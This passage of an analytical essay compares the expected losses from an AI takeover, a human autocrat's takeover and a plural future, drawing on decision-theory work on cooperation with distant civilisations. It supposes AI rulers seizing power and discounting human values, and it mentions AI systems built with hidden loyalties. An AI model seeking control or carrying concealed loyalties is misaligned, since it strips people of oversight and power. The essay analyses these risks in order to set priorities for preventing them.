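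If a ruler kept a promise to leave others a tenth of everything, those people could trade with one another. Judged by values that are linear in resources, their share would yield about a tenth of what a fully plural future would, or 0.05 in this example. That is much better than almost nothing, but the ruler would have provided it by giving up some control.

### Cooperating with distant civilisations

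A ruler with nobody nearby to trade with might still cooperate with civilisations too far away to contact. The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are two copies of one computer program and can't communicate. Each copy will almost certainly make the same choice as the other, so a copy that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too.

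*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this reasoning to a very large universe, where some civilisations would probably make decisions much as ours does but want different things. If a ruler here spends some resources on their values, this is evidence that similar rulers elsewhere are doing the same for values other than their own. Nobody has to check whether the others cooperate. The civilisations that help a ruler's cause need not be the ones the ruler helps.

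Whether this is a good reason to cooperate depends on a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, including news about what others are doing. The standard form of causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, so a ruler who accepted it would consider cooperating with places they could never affect a waste of resources. According to Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a newer approach called functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory also support cooperation.

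The ruler must also care about what happens in places they will never see or affect. A ruler who wants shrines only in their own galaxies gains nothing from shrines elsewhere.

The ruler also has to believe that the right mix of civilisations exists. Treutlein shows that no trade is possible if a ruler is certain that all the others share the ruler's values, because there is nobody different to trade with. In one of his examples, there are two kinds of civilisation, and each can spend resources on its own values or on the other kind's. The value produced for each kind grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If each kind thinks half of the others share its values, both do best to split their resources equally between the two sets of values, and both get about 41% more value than without cooperating. If each kind thinks only a tenth of the others hold the opposite values, both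 do best to devote about 1.2% of their resources to those values, and the gain falls to about 0.6%.

Gains shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources. If value is linear and each civilisation is equally good at producing either kind, the same calculation gives no gain. So cooperation, whether distant or nearby, adds little between parties with linear values unless they can find a hybrid good or are better at producing different things.

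People who have lost power to the ruler would benefit only if some of the distant cooperators hold values like theirs. Oesterheld argues that, to get the full gains, everyone who cooperates should maximise the same weighted sum of all their values. A ruler who did this might spend some resources on the defeated people's values because some distant cooperators share them. Choosing the weights is difficult, since parties who can't communicate can't negotiate. Treutlein warns that some ways of setting them would leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural choice for everyone, but finds that some groups might still do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves.

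Both humans and AI systems could have this option, but they might use it differently. An AI might think its choices reveal more about what other AI systems will do than about what biological creatures will do, and so give human values little weight. Treutlein notes that if the gains are vast, it becomes more important for AI systems to share the views on decision theory that humans would reach on reflection. In that case, a human ruler could be much better than an AI with the wrong decision theory. This is speculative for now, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject states that the group does not currently treat it as a research priority.

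The forum reader thought that MacAskill's case against autocracy ignored such cooperation, and worried that a competitive world might miss the opportunity because of bad philosophy. But the parties in a plural future could also cooperate with distant civilisations. Oesterheld's practical advice includes promoting moral pluralism and ordinary cooperation between people who can affect one another. Distant cooperation therefore favours a single ruler only if that ruler is more likely than a divided world to understand and act on it.

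### Having no rivals

The clearest advantage of single rule is that no domestic rival can extort a ruler whose control is secure, whether that ruler is a human or an AI. A ruler who still fears a coup may have to threaten others and defend against their threats.

Having a single ruler would prevent the harm that threats do in a plural future, but that alone does not create anything good. If threats would have reduced the value of a plural future to 0 and the ruler's future is worth 0.0001, the ruler's advantage is 0.0001. The advantage is large only if threats would have pushed the plural future's value well below 0. A ruler who enjoys cruelty would cancel this advantage, and Davidson thinks a human ruler is more likely to enjoy cruelty than an AI ruler is.

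A ruler also has no free-rider problem, and in some cases would fund more of a shared good than many people would. But someone who has lost power gains from this only if the ruler wants the same good and would not rather spend everything on private projects.

### The comparison with trade included

None of the four routes reliably lets a ruler recover the gains from trade. A ruler who hedged generously, kept promises or cooperated at a distance could do much better than one who did none of these, and anyone who expects human rulers to do any of these should give them a higher score. For most linear views, a ruler would have to hedge a lot to come anywhere near a plural future that scored 0.5.

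The table gives illustrative scores for a person with linear values who is not the ruler. The ruler shares this person's values only if humans converge. Each loss is the score for the plural future minus the score under a single ruler.

| Case | Human ruler | AI ruler | Plural future | Loss from human takeover | Loss from AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence, no trade | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000099 |
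| No convergence, with trade | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.499999 |
| Humans converge, but AI systems do not | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.499999 |
| No convergence, and carried-out threats cancel the gains from trade | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000099 |

Without trade, this person loses nothing on average from a human takeover and very little from an AI takeover. With trade, both losses rise to almost exactly 0.5. The human ruler is still a hundred times better than the AI, but the two losses now differ by only about 0.02%. Trade gives no reason to prefer one ruler over the other, but the stakes for this person now depend mostly on whether power ends up with one party or many.

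If trade brought the plural future only to 0.01 instead of 0.5, the two losses would still be nearly equal, at 0.0099 and 0.009999. They stay close as long as both rulers score far below the plural future.

If humans converge and AI systems do not, an AI takeover loses nearly everything that a human takeover would preserve. The human ruler's score of 0.5 assumes that the ruler reflects well and acts on the result. If only one ruler in five would do so, and the rest would score near zero, the average falls to 0.1 and a human takeover loses 0.4.

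Someone who isn't sure which case holds can weigh them by probability. Suppose they assign 70% to no convergence with successful trade, 10% to convergence among humans alone and 20% to threats that cancel the gains. The expected loss is then about 0.35 from a human takeover and about 0.40 from an AI takeover. If only one human ruler in five would reflect well, the expected loss from a human takeover rises to 0.39. On either estimate, they should consider an AI takeover worse, but not by much.

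For people with satiable values, who rules could still matter more than anything trade adds, since one ruler might leave humanity a few star systems and another might leave it nothing. Cruelty could also make the choice of ruler matter to almost everyone. A ruler who scored −0.5 would cause twice the loss of one who merely wasted the universe.

### What this means for priorities

How much effort should go into preventing each kind of takeover depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takeover has a 10% chance, human takeover has a 5% chance, and the future is otherwise plural, with successful trade and no convergence. The expected losses are then 0.05 for AI takeover and 0.025 for human takeover. The two are about equally bad, but preventing AI takeover would deserve more attention because it is more likely. If human takeover were more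 likely, preventing it would deserve more attention instead.

Lowering either probability by one percentage point would raise the expected score by about 0.005, so the priority depends on which is easier to lower. Forethought thinks that plenty of people already work against autocracy in general, but they often neglect how advanced AI could make it more likely.

Some measures reduce one risk but increase the other. A single national project to build superintelligence might be more careful than several competing ones, but whoever ran it could end up with all the power. Suppose it would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 7% and raise the chance of human takeover from 5% to 9%. Without trade, this looks like an improvement, because a human ruler scores higher than an AI and as high as a plural future. With trade, the project lowers the expected score by 0.005, because the total chance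 of a single ruler rises from 15% to 16%.

Forethought sees this danger in plans that rely on one leader. It thinks the most promising versions are a lead by one country that divides power internally (for example, among several companies), a lead by a coalition of democracies, or a fully global project. Countries essential to the chip industry, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could also use that position to keep some bargaining power.

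Other measures could work against both kinds of takeover. Forethought summarises an analysis in which Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that someone could build AI systems with undetectable loyalty to one person. Better tests for hidden loyalties might also reveal unintended goals. Forethought suggests strong information security, rules that require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and more than one supplier of military AI. Giving AI systems some welfare and economic rights could reduce their incentive to take over, though such rights would probably need international agreement to be effective.

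Making a plural future work could be worth as much as making it more likely. If the chances of takeover stay the same but threats have a 20% chance of cancelling the gains from trade, preventing human takeover entirely would add about 0.02 to the expected score, while halving the danger from threats would add about 0.04. Someone who expected threats to usually push the score well below zero would have reason to prefer either ruler to a plural future, and to want some protection against threats before power was widely shared.
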